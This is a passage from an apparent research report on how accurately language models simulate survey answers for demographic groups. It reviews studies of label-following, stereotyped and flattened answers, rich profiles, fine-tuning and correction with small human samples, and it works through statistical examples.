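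The results for Andorra and Uruguay suggest that models do well on small populations that agree with larger ones, though this evidence again covers only the models' default answers. The result for Japan suggests that models can still do poorly on a population that has written a lot online if its views differ from those of other populations, but it comes from one question and an old model. The experiment with added text supports the training-data hypothesis, though the effect was small.

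None of these studies counted how much text each group had contributed. That is possible with a model such as OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. Researchers could estimate the amount of text t by each group, measure the distance d between the group's real answers and the population's average answer, and fit

$$\text{error}=\alpha+\beta d+\gamma\log t$$

over many groups and questions. If a shortage of text makes simulations worse, γ should be negative even among groups whose answers are equally far from the average. If the pull toward the common answer is enough, γ should be close to zero and β should be large. Text about each group would need a separate term, because outsiders' descriptions could raise the error while the group's own writing lowers it.

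## Do models answer from the person or from the group label?

A model trained on plenty of text by a group can still misrepresent the group's members if it doesn't use the information it has about each of them. Suppose a digital twin's profile gives a woman's income as over $100,000, but her earlier answers show that she has no savings and worries about paying her bills. If the model predicts that she owns shares because people with her income usually do, it is label-following, which means it relies more on the group label in the prompt than on the information about the individual.

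Comparing simulated groups with real ones won't reveal whether a model answers from the person or from the group label. Americans with high incomes are more likely to own shares, so a simulation that uses only income will get that difference right.

### Giving each respondent a stranger's profile

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku mixed up the profiles to separate the label from the person. They used a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality (1,000 respondents and 63 questions) and the American part of a 2023 international survey on national identity (1,513 respondents and 27 questions). For each question, they gave a model eight of the respondent's answers to other questions, and it assigned a probability to each option. They tested eleven models with downloadable weights on both surveys, and GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on only the Pew one. The figures below are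 for the median of the eleven models unless stated otherwise.

Each model answered once with no profile, once with the respondent's own 15-item profile, and once with the profile of a randomly chosen respondent. In this last, shuffled version, the eight earlier answers still belonged to the real person. The prompt for the woman in the example might combine her worries about bills with the profile of a retired man in Texas.

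Roughly, the simulated gap between two groups is the sum of two parts, one from the profile and one from the earlier answers. The two parts can't be separated when respondents keep their real profiles. After the profiles are shuffled, grouping the simulated answers by the profile shown in the prompt measures the first part, and grouping them by the respondents' real attributes measures the second.

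Real people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the shuffled simulation, Wang, Shan and Ku found a gap of 51 points when they grouped the answers by the income in the prompt, and 2 points when they grouped them by the respondents' real incomes.

They repeated this for every difference between groups that was at least 5 points among real people and too large to be chance, about 1,300 in each survey. This is the share that the models reproduced:

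| Profile in the prompt | Answers grouped by | Pew survey | National identity survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own | Real attributes | 42% | 38% |
| A stranger's | Attributes in the prompt | 36% | 25% |
| A stranger's | Real attributes | 12% | 12% |

Following the label isn't always a mistake. It is reasonable to use a person's income to guess whether she owns shares, though the guess may be wrong if the income is somebody else's. Wang, Shan and Ku therefore gave the same shuffled profiles to a logistic regression trained on other respondents' answers to each question. The regression also followed the label, but it reproduced 27% of the differences between people's real groups in the Pew data, while the language models reproduced 12%. In the national identity survey, its advantage was small (15% compared with 12%).

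Seven of the models also answered from a person's real profile without any of that person's earlier answers. They reproduced 40% of the Pew differences this way and 42% when they also had eight earlier answers, so the extra information about the person hardly improved the group comparisons.

A genuine profile also did little for most other estimates. It reduced the error in predicting individual answers by 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the other. Without a profile, the models' estimates for the whole sample had a total variation distance of 22 to 51 points from the real answers, and a genuine profile reduced this distance by less than a point. A stranger's profile helped about as much, except with GPT-6.1 Terra, where it gave only a third of the improvement that a genuine one did.

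### Which differences survive

With genuine profiles, the models still missed 55% of the real differences between groups, and the typical simulated gap was only about a fifth of its real size. The logistic regression reproduced 82% of the Pew differences. It was trained on human answers to the same questions, which a company simulating a new survey wouldn't have, but its result shows how much information the profiles and earlier answers contained.

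The models reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%. For example, white respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority, but in seven of the eleven models the two groups were within 5 points of each other.

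The models reversed some differences between groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models' simulated answers, atheists were more likely to say so. About one in nine of the clear differences that the models produced were in the wrong direction. Two small models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, produced over half of the reversals in the Pew survey. GPT-6.1 Terra reversed only about 1% of the real differences, though it missed another 41%.

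The eleven models also reversed some differences between age groups. When they showed a clear difference in attitudes between age groups in the Pew survey, it was in the wrong direction 37% of the time, compared with 33% for religious affiliation. These comparisons include all adult age groups, so they don't show that the models were worse for older people in particular.

### Why religion and ethnic origin come out worst

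For religious affiliation, the typical simulated gap was 63% of its real size on questions about circumstances and zero on questions about attitudes. For ethnic origin in the national identity survey, the typical gap was 1% of its real size. Almost half of the clear differences the models produced between ethnic groups went in the opposite direction from the real ones. In six models, simulated people of Mexican origin were less likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but among real respondents, people of Mexican origin were more likely to consider it important.

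In the Pew survey, the eleven models together reproduced 63% of the real differences between income groups and 25% of those between religious groups. The mix of questions explains part of this 38-point gap. Attitudes accounted for 84% of the religious differences, compared with 49% of the income differences. If the income differences had involved the same mix of attitudes and circumstances as the religious ones, the models would have reproduced about 49% of them, which accounts for 14 points of the gap.

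Models also seem to make little use of these particular labels. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models with 15 Pew surveys, using every combination of traits that at least 20 real people shared. In 75% to 82% of the groups defined by two traits, one trait alone predicted the simulated answers better than the two added together. Adding a third trait had almost no effect. Which trait dominated was close to arbitrary, except that the models systematically disregarded race and religion, the traits that most influence real people's opinions.

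That explains why the gaps shrink but not why some reverse. The logistic regression didn't reverse the differences between people of Mexican and English origin, so the respondents' own answers don't explain why the models did. Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that the models learned the association from text, though their experiment can't confirm it. In any case, a researcher who gives a model somebody's religion discloses sensitive information for little gain in accuracy.

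### When the profile includes a party

The profiles in that experiment left out political party and ideology. Models rely on party very heavily when they have it.

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, simulated answers to 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which had over 17,000 respondents. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract counts 18 models while its tables list about 30. The most accurate model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72% of individual answers and made about a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority's opinion. Shor and colleagues used regressions to compare which traits predicted the real and simulated answers. The models relied heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. Every model they compared by party had a larger typical error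 for Republicans than for Democrats, which agrees with Pew's result but not with Verasight's latest one.

Chen and colleagues used the General Social Survey to measure the same reliance. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real respondents, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation among real respondents and up to about 67% among simulated ones.

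These percentages can rise even if the gap between the groups stays the same. Suppose political views account for 0.1 of a total variance of 1.0, or 10%. If a simulation keeps that 0.1 but reduces the variance among people with the same views from 0.9 to 0.05, political views now explain 67%. This flattening alone could produce figures like those Chen and colleagues found.

But newer models do exaggerate the gap itself. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave several recent models each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The difference between Democrats and Republicans was too large, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation as it does among real people. Answers on different subjects were also correlated 1.6 to 4.7 times as strongly as real people's, so the simulated public was too ideologically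 consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure. It answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent.

A model can make both kinds of error at once, exaggerating the difference between parties while barely responding to race or religion. The way answers are collected may also affect the results, since Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the models' probabilities, while Pew drew a single answer from each simulated person.

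Leaving party out of the prompt may only shift the problem to another label. *Answering the persona, not the person* simulated 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and found that the model relied mainly on a few of whichever attributes remained.

### People whose attributes point in different directions

Suppose support for a policy starts at 50%. Being a Democrat raises it by 20 points and being a Republican lowers it by 20. Being Black raises it by 25 points and being white lowers it by 5. Now suppose a model ignores race and exaggerates the effect of party from 20 points to 35.

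| Group | Real support | Simulated support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Democrats | 95% | 85% | −10 |
| White Democrats | 65% | 85% | +20 |
| White Republicans | 25% | 15% | −10 |
| Black Republicans | 55% | 15% | −40 |

With p for the real effect of party, k for how many times the model exaggerates it, and r for the effect of race that the model ignores,

$$\text{error}=(k-1)\,p-r$$

For Black Democrats, party and race both raise support, so exaggerating one partly makes up for ignoring the other. For Black Republicans, race raises support but party lowers it, so the two errors add up. The example assumes that the effects of party and race are additive, which is roughly what Rennard and Xypolopoulos found among real people.

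Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found that 44.5% of American liberals and conservatives hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They asked seven models, all now old, to write statements as a person with a given identity and opinion, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. On political topics, 92.5% of the statements supported the given opinion when it was typical of the group, compared with 75.9% when it was unusual. The drop was smaller for race (89.1% to 81.2%) and gender (82.8% to 78.1%). The models sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion even though the prompt stated the opposite one.

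*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) presents a method for simulating people whose views conflict, but reports that the model still often gives them one consistent outlook. Part of the method trains the model to be consistent, which may make this worse.

Shor and colleagues tested simulations of Black Republicans directly, though only with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average error was no higher for the 121 Black Republicans (27 points) than for white Republicans (29 points). However, the model identified the majority opinion of Black Republicans on only 50% of the issues, compared with 83% for white Republicans. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that accuracy falls substantially for rare groups.

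Both results can be true if Black Republicans are more evenly divided. A 27-point error can put the majority on the wrong side if real support is 60%, but not if it is 15%. With only 121 people, the real majority is also uncertain on the closest issues. Still, the simulation was no better than a coin toss at identifying which side most Black Republicans were on.

### Measuring caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) studied a related problem in free text. In *CoMPosT*, they defined a caricature as a simulation that distinguishes a group from other people and exaggerates the traits that distinguish it. The definition requires exaggeration as well as difference because groups sometimes really do differ.

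They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of people. To test whether a group stood out, they trained a classifier to distinguish its replies from those of an unspecified "person". To measure exaggeration, they compared each reply with two extremes: what the model wrote about the topic without a persona, and what it wrote as the persona without a topic. With s for how closely a text resembles the second extreme rather than the first,

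$$\text{exaggeration}=\frac{s_{\text{persona and topic}}-s_{\text{topic only}}}{s_{\text{persona only}}-s_{\text{topic only}}}$$

A score near 0 means the reply is about the topic, and a score near 1 means it is mostly about the identity. For example, when asked to comment on computers and electronics as a non-binary person, GPT-4 wrote about identity instead. In the interviews, the most exaggerated personas were non-binary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle Eastern. In the forum comments, broad and uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, presumably because they left the model more room to write about the identity.

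The method has no human benchmark, so it can't show how much real 80-year-olds mention their age. It also misses stereotypes that appear whatever the topic. For example, GPT-4's simulated woman praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet simulations of women had low caricature scores. A low score therefore doesn't rule out the essentialising that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson described.

### The same facts in different words

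If a model responds mainly to labels, the way a prompt presents them should matter. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of prompt on five open models. Each prompt addressed the model directly, described somebody in the third person or used an interview format, and gave the person's identity as a phrase ("a Hispanic woman"), as a list of categories or through a title and surname.

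Interviews and surnames made the models' self-descriptions less stereotyped and more varied. The effect was sometimes large. When an English prompt explicitly described a Hispanic person in the third person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 99% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English. In the interview format, it wrote all of them in English.

Survey answers changed less. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the average Wasserstein distance from real Pew answers was 0.14 with most prompts and 0.12 with an interview that stated the identity explicitly, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Surnames alone didn't help. The model was most accurate for Black Americans and least accurate for white Americans, the reverse of what Pew found with digital twins. Lutz and colleagues didn't vary the order of the answer options, which may have affected these scores.

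Shor and colleagues changed only the order of the facts in the profile. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo simulate 200 respondents with 100 random orders. Across the orders, support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. On each of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest runs differed by 6 to 20 points.

Those are the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation was only 1 to 4 points. Some of this variation could come from randomness in the generated answers, which can produce a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points with 200 people. Repeating a single order 100 times would show how much the order itself contributes. Even so, a researcher who ran one of the extreme orders couldn't tell from that run alone that it was extreme.

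Adding a persona might not improve a model's answers at all. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without eight personal attributes on 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. With personas, the share of individual answers that matched the real respondents' answers fell from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama 2 13B and rose from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3 4B. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing scored 27.3%.

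Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas can shift errors onto underrepresented groups. This can clearly happen, as when age labels made some loneliness estimates worse, but it wasn't the general pattern in their results. The largest changes were mostly in tiny groups, such as four farm owners, where they could easily be noise. For the 45 people with the least education, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.2% with Llama and from 33.7% to 36.1% with Qwen. It also rose for people with low incomes. The results are better evidence that personas have erratic effects on small groups than that they consistently harm disadvantaged ones.

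### Why reproducing known differences isn't enough

A common way to validate a simulation is to check that it reproduces known differences between groups. This check proves little, because models given shuffled profiles reproduced nearly as many of the Pew differences between the groups labeled in the prompts as models given genuine profiles. A company that ran this check could get nearly the same result even if its software had attached every profile to the wrong person.

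Passing the check shows only that the model associates a label with an answer, not that it can tell apart people who share the label. For example, a simulation in which nearly all high-income customers own shares wouldn't help a bank find out which of them don't.

Cheng and colleagues add that known differences may appear in a model's training text, so the model could be recalling a published result. Asking people whether the simulated answers seem realistic is no more reliable, because people are more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. Errors would therefore be hardest to notice for the groups that researchers know least about.

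A better check is to look at how each person's answers fit together. *Answering the persona, not the person* estimated how many independent ways people differ across 15 attitude questions. The number would be one if everyone's answers followed from a single left-right scale. It was nearly ten for real Europeans and about five for simulated ones. A simulation could match every group's average on all 15 questions and still produce people who differ in too few ways.

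Survey organisations can also run the shuffling test without new interviews, using questions they have already asked. They would group the answers by people's real attributes and compare the result with a regression that has the same information. But a good result on old questions might not carry over to new ones. Wang, Shan and Ku expect label-following to be stronger on questions asked later, because a person's earlier answers may reveal less about the new answer, making the model depend more on the profile.

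## Can richer profiles, fine-tuning or a small human sample close the gap?

If a model relies on the group label because it has little other information about the person, researchers can give it more. They can also train it on real survey answers, or correct its estimates with a small sample of real people. These methods often raise average accuracy, but the groups that models simulate worst may not benefit much. For example, if a method cuts the error from 6 points to 2 for graduates and from 10 points to 9 for people without degrees, it helps both groups but widens the gap between them from 4 points to 7.

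### Profiles built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to ask 1,052 American adults about their life story, family, work and views on society. Each interview lasted about two hours, and the interviewer made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants also answered the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions.

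With a short demographic profile, the model got 60.4% of answers right, barely more than the 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer. With the interview, it got 69.4% right, and with the interview plus the person's other survey answers, it got 72.8%. When people were asked the same questions again, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

Park and colleagues measured disparity as the accuracy for the best-simulated group minus the accuracy for the worst-simulated one, in percentage points:

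| Groups defined by | Demographic profile | Interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Average accuracy rose by 12 points and the education gap shrank by more than half, so accuracy for the worst-simulated education group must have risen a lot. The remaining gaps for ideology, education and income were no larger than the gaps between groups in how consistently people repeated their own answers (5.2, 3.5 and 3.9 points). This is the best evidence so far that a repair can help the groups that models simulate worst.

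However, the demographic profile listed only ideology, party, race, gender and age, while the interview usually also revealed a person's education and income. Some of the improvement might therefore come from these two facts, which could be given in a single sentence. A fairer comparison would add them to the profile.

More information didn't always help. The gap grew for religious attendance, and giving the model only the interview raised the gap between racial groups from 1.8 points to 3.6. When the model also had the survey answers, the racial gap was not significantly different from the gap with the demographic profile.

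The sample also included few of the people this report is about. Only 2.3% of participants, about 24 people, hadn't finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. Everyone came from an online panel and was willing to talk to a computer for two hours. People who avoid online surveys may be harder to simulate, and a company can't build this kind of profile for people it can't reach.

Park and three of his colleagues founded or hold shares in Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fifth researcher founded a similar company. They collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, but revised the study afterwards.

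### Twins that answer unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from rich profiles in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made a "digital twin" of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared the people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

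To calculate their accuracy score, they divide the distance between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
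| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers scored 0.629, so all three accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The full profile was no more accurate than the demographic one, though it ranked people somewhat better.

Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a twin's accuracy from demographic traits, so they could compare groups by varying one trait at a time. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. This analysis covered only twins with full profiles, so it shows that 500 answers didn't remove the gap, but it can't show whether they narrowed it.

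The advantage for moderates may come from flattening, since the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin that always answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1.0 for a person who also answers 4, but 0.5 for a person who answers 1 or 7. Any group whose members often choose the ends of the scale will therefore look badly simulated. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether this also explains the gaps by education and income.

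The two studies probably disagree mainly because of how closely the profile matched the questions. When Park and colleagues gave the model a person's survey answers, they removed only the question it had to predict. A model predicting someone's view of premarital sex could therefore see that person's view of sex between teenagers. A personality test has no item so closely related to a question about hiring algorithms. The choice of model seems to matter less, since Peng and colleagues also tried newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better. The shuffled-profile experiments also suggest that the match between profile and question matters, because eight earlier answers hardly improved the group comparisons there.

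A bank or hospital that already holds answers on closely related subjects could therefore gain a lot from rich profiles, but a company with a new product probably can't expect the same gain.

### Older Europeans and retirement

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) tested rich profiles for simulating people aged 50 and over. The study used Qwen 3 14B, a fairly small model, to simulate 5,461 respondents from France, Germany and Spain in SHARE, a large European survey of ageing. One profile of each respondent contained only seven demographic traits, and the other added about 175 of the person's survey answers.

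With the longer profile, the average total variation distance from the real answers fell from 0.422 to 0.280 over 15 questions, and it was lower on 12 of them. It fell from 0.51 to 0.13 for how people rated their health, and from 0.64 to 0.15 for how often they need help reading medical instructions. But it rose from 0.29 to 0.31 for whether they had recently been sad or depressed. The loneliness study found large errors on a similar subject, so a charity for older people shouldn't assume that a longer profile will fix those errors.

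The simulation also reproduced financial knowledge poorly. When asked what €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest, respondents simulated from demographics almost always answered correctly, while many real people got it wrong or didn't know. The longer profile reduced this error, but a distance of 0.37 remained. A pension provider relying on the simulation would overestimate how well its customers understand interest.

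The model had access to answers to closely related questions, as in Park and colleagues' survey condition. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, predicted individual answers better than the model on 11 of the 15 questions, but it had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the same question.

Both kinds of simulated respondent were too optimistic overall about reaching a given old age, but they correctly became less confident of it as they got older. So the model captured at least one difference among older people. But every respondent was over 50, so the study can't show whether richer profiles narrow the gap between old and young. That would require running the same test on younger people, because richer profiles might reduce the errors in simulating them by more.

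### Training on each group's answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself instead of the prompt. Suh and colleagues trained four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, using the share of each of 22 groups that chose each option. With p for the real shares and q for the model's probabilities, training minimised

$$\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

This penalty, like the one in ordinary training on text, is smallest when the model matches the real shares, including the minority's. Training on only the most common answer worked much worse.

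After training, the average earth mover's distance on Pew questions about other topics fell to between 0.094 and 0.106, depending on the model. The best ordinary prompt had a distance of 0.138, and the noise floor was 0.031. For Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, training removed 38% to 54% of the avoidable error (the part above each group's own floor) in each of the 22 groups. Suh and colleagues think the gains were so even because each group supplied the same number of training examples, regardless of its size.

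They also tested groups that weren't in the training data, including every age group. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Group | Before training | After training | Avoidable error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 42% |
| Aged 50–64 | 0.154 | 0.101 | 38% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44% |
| Less than high school | 0.161 | 0.101 | 51% |
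| Postgraduates | 0.174 | 0.106 | 43% |

The gains extended to age groups that the model hadn't trained on, and the gap between the best- and worst-simulated age groups halved, from 0.044 to 0.022. But people over 65 were the worst-simulated group both before and after training. The gap between them and the youngest adults nearly doubled, from 0.010 to 0.019, because the youngest gained more.

The education results don't show whether training fixes the usual problem of lower accuracy for less educated people, because the untrained model was already more accurate for people who hadn't finished high school than for postgraduates. Most studies of assistants find the opposite, though this result resembles the early finding that base models come closest to the views of people with lower incomes.

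The groups left out of training weren't entirely new to the model. Americans over 65 also belong to groups it trained on, such as Protestants, Republicans and women, so their answers were included in those groups' shares. People whom surveys rarely reach contribute little to any group's shares, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training would help the model simulate them more accurately.

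Still, the trained model learned something about how groups differ. In real surveys, people's answers differ more the further apart they are in education. The model's predictions followed this pattern only after training, and they did so across all six levels of education, although it had trained on only two education groups. Da Silva and colleagues' fine-tuning for whole countries had the opposite effect.

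Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had much less success with the same training data. On two newer Pew questions, the trained models' average answers were off by 45% and 33%. Untrained models with a demographic prompt were off by 48% and 31%, so training made almost no difference. When the researchers asked what people had eaten the day before, the trained models' calorie estimate was off by 181%, compared with 88% for the untrained models. Training on multiple-choice questions probably doesn't prepare a model well for listing a day's meals.

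### Correcting the average with real people

On a typical question, the twins' average answer differed from the real people's average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues note that asking ten real people would produce about the same error. A small human sample is therefore a serious alternative to a simulation, and a researcher can also combine the two.

Prediction-powered inference does this by measuring the simulation's average error on a small human sample and subtracting it from the simulated estimate. Suppose a researcher uses the profiles of 2,000 people over 65 to simulate their answers, and 70% of the simulated answers support a policy. She then interviews 50 people drawn at random from the same population. Of these, 58% support the policy, but the simulation gives 72% for the same 50 people. The simulation is 14 points too high, so her corrected estimate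 is 70 − 14 = 56%.

Write $\bar f_N$ for the average simulated answer over all N profiles, $\bar y_n$ for the average real answer in the sample of n people, and $\bar f_n$ for the average simulated answer for those same n people. Then

$$\text{estimate}=\bar f_N+(\bar y_n-\bar f_n)=\bar y_n-(\bar f_n-\bar f_N)$$

In the second form, the estimate starts from the real 58%. The simulation gives 72% for these 50 people and 70% for everyone, which suggests that the sample happens to be 2 points too supportive, so the estimate moves down to 56%. The result would be the same if the simulation were another 10 points too high for everybody.

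A constant error therefore doesn't affect the estimate, however large it is. The simulation only has to show which people are more supportive than others. If it gives every person the same answer, $\bar f_n$ equals $\bar f_N$ and the estimate is the average of the 50 interviews.

### Why 50 people may be worth 78, or only 52

An unreliable simulation shouldn't move the estimate by the full 2 points. Researchers therefore multiply the adjustment by a weight λ:

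$$\text{estimate}=\bar y_n-\lambda(\bar f_n-\bar f_N)$$

Let σ with a subscript be the standard deviation of the real answers (y) or the simulated ones (f), and let r be the correlation between them. If N is very large, $\bar f_N$ is almost free of sampling noise, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2-2\lambda r\sigma_y\sigma_f+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when $\lambda=r\sigma_y/\sigma_f$. Putting that value back in gives

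$$\frac{\sigma_y^2(1-r^2)}{n}$$

Without a simulation, the variance would be $\sigma_y^2/n$. So n interviews combined with a simulation are as precise as $n/(1-r^2)$ interviews alone:

| Correlation r | What 50 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 52 |
| 0.4 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 139 |

The gain from adding simulated answers to a small human sample depends on the square of their correlation with real answers, so weak simulations add almost nothing. Peng and colleagues' full profiles, which contain more than 500 answers from each participant, raised the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. With that increase, 50 interviews plus simulations are as informative as 52 interviews alone, up from 51.

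Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 on questions with ordered answers, which would make 50 interviews as informative as about 85. The 0.64 is an estimate for the attitudes behind the answers. The correlation between the recorded answers would be lower, but the gain could still be substantial.

The choice of λ, the weight given to the simulated answers, also matters. If the real and simulated answers vary equally and have a correlation of 0.2, full weight (λ = 1) makes 50 interviews only as precise as 31 would be alone, because the adjustment adds more noise than it removes. Krsteski and colleagues combined 100 real answers with simulated ones from four methods on three questions, one about diet and two from Pew. With full weight, the combined estimate was less precise than the 100 real answers alone in all 12 cases, by 14% to 73%. With λ chosen from the data, it was more precise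 in all 12, but only by 1% to 14%. By the formula, a 14% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

The main result is that correction reduced the four methods' average errors from 35–86% to 3–5%. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from the 100 real people, because their answers alone would give an unbiased estimate and the simulation added so little precision.

### Which groups gain from the correction

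How much a simulation improves an estimate about one group depends on how well its answers correlate with real answers within that group. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equally large. A simulation that answers by party alone has every Democrat say yes and every Republican say no. Over the whole population, its answers have a correlation of 0.6 with the real ones, so combining them with 50 interviews gives an estimate about as precise as 78 interviews would alone. But among Republicans, the simulated answers are all the same, so they add no precision to an estimate from 50 interviews with Republicans.

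Flattening and label-following therefore limit this correction as well. It removes the model's error about a group's average, but it helps a group less when the model can't distinguish between its members. Direct estimation has the same limitation. It did better than personas for lonely older people, but it produces one figure for the whole group, so it can't show whether a particular sample of 50 is unusual.

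Suppose a survey interviews 950 people from a majority and 50 from a minority, and the correlation is 0.6 within the majority but 0.2 within the minority. The correction makes the 950 interviews worth 1,484 and the 50 worth 52. The standard error falls by 20% for the majority and by 2% for the minority. Both estimates are unbiased, but the majority's was already far more precise, and the correction increases the difference in precision. Interviewing 50 more people from the minority would cut that group's standard error by 29%.

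The weight is also hard to choose with only 50 people. A correlation of 0.2 would have a standard error of about 0.14, so the researcher can barely tell whether the simulation is useful. If all 50 come from an online panel, the correction will move the estimate towards the views of older people who are online.

### When everybody gets the same correction

Subtracting the population's average error from every group's estimate can make the estimate for a minority less accurate. A researcher might use this correction because interviewing enough people from every group is expensive. Suppose the simulation's estimate is 4 points too high for the majority and 6 points too low for a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The average error is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 points. Subtracting 3 points from both estimates leaves the majority's 1 point too high and the minority's 9 points too low.

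Krsteski and colleagues tried a shared correction of this kind on their diet survey, using fine-tuned models and 100 real people. These are the errors in average calorie intake:

| Group | Fine-tuning only | With shared correction |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Men | 13.9% | 8.7% |
| White | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Black | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Mexican American | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Income $35,000–$44,999 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
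| Income $100,000 and over | 8.3% | 5.5% |

The estimates improved for six of the seven groups but got worse for women. Relative to the starting errors, they improved about as much for the two minorities as for white people. The gap between men and women still shrank from 9.2 points to 1.4, partly because the error for women grew, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that a repair worked.

Krsteski and colleagues write that 100 answers can bring estimates for subpopulations within 5% of the truth, but the estimates for three of these seven groups were still more than 5% off. They also warn that if the human sample contains few members of a minority, the correction can follow the majority's pattern and increase the error for the minority.

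### Dividing the interviews between training and correction

A researcher can use a person's real answers to train the model or to correct it, but not both. A trained model usually makes smaller errors on the people it was trained on than on anyone else, so correcting it with those same people's answers would understate its error.

Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 1,000 answers from the diet survey between training and correction. The final error was lowest with 20% for training and 80% for correction. Sampling theory largely predicts this, because cutting the number of people used for correction from 800 to 200 roughly doubles the sampling error, which the better-trained model would have to offset. The researchers caution that the best split may differ for other surveys.

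By contrast, *Beyond the Mean* found that fine-tuning on a small pilot sample from a survey about COVID-19 misinformation did better than both prompting and prediction-powered inference on nearly all of the paper's measures. But those measures included how well the simulation matched individuals and how well it reproduced the relationships between people's traits and their answers. Prediction-powered inference was unlikely to do well on these because it corrects an average, not the individual answers. Krsteski and colleagues also recommend using all the data for training if the aim is a model that can answer follow-up questions.

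Neither division solves the problem for a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, using 80% of 1,000 interviews for correction includes only about 40 of its members. Researchers can instead deliberately recruit more people from that group, and Suh and colleagues suggest using a model's predictions to decide which groups need extra recruitment. Because the predictions would only help plan the human survey, their errors could waste some interviews without biasing the results.

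## Should simulated answers ever replace those of marginalised or older people?

Every method that reliably removes a simulation's errors for a group needs answers from some of its real members. Critics object to leaving those members out altogether, and are mostly concerned about older people and marginalised groups, meaning groups long excluded from decisions. They argue that decisions will rest on wrong facts about the group, that a wrong portrayal harms the group even if nobody acts on it, and that people have a claim to speak for themselves. A perfectly accurate simulation would resolve the first two objections, but the group's members still wouldn't be speaking for themselves.

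### Decisions that rest on wrong facts

The models reversed the age gap in loneliness, which could mislead a charity that relied on their answers. A hospital that tests its leaflets on simulated patients takes a similar risk.

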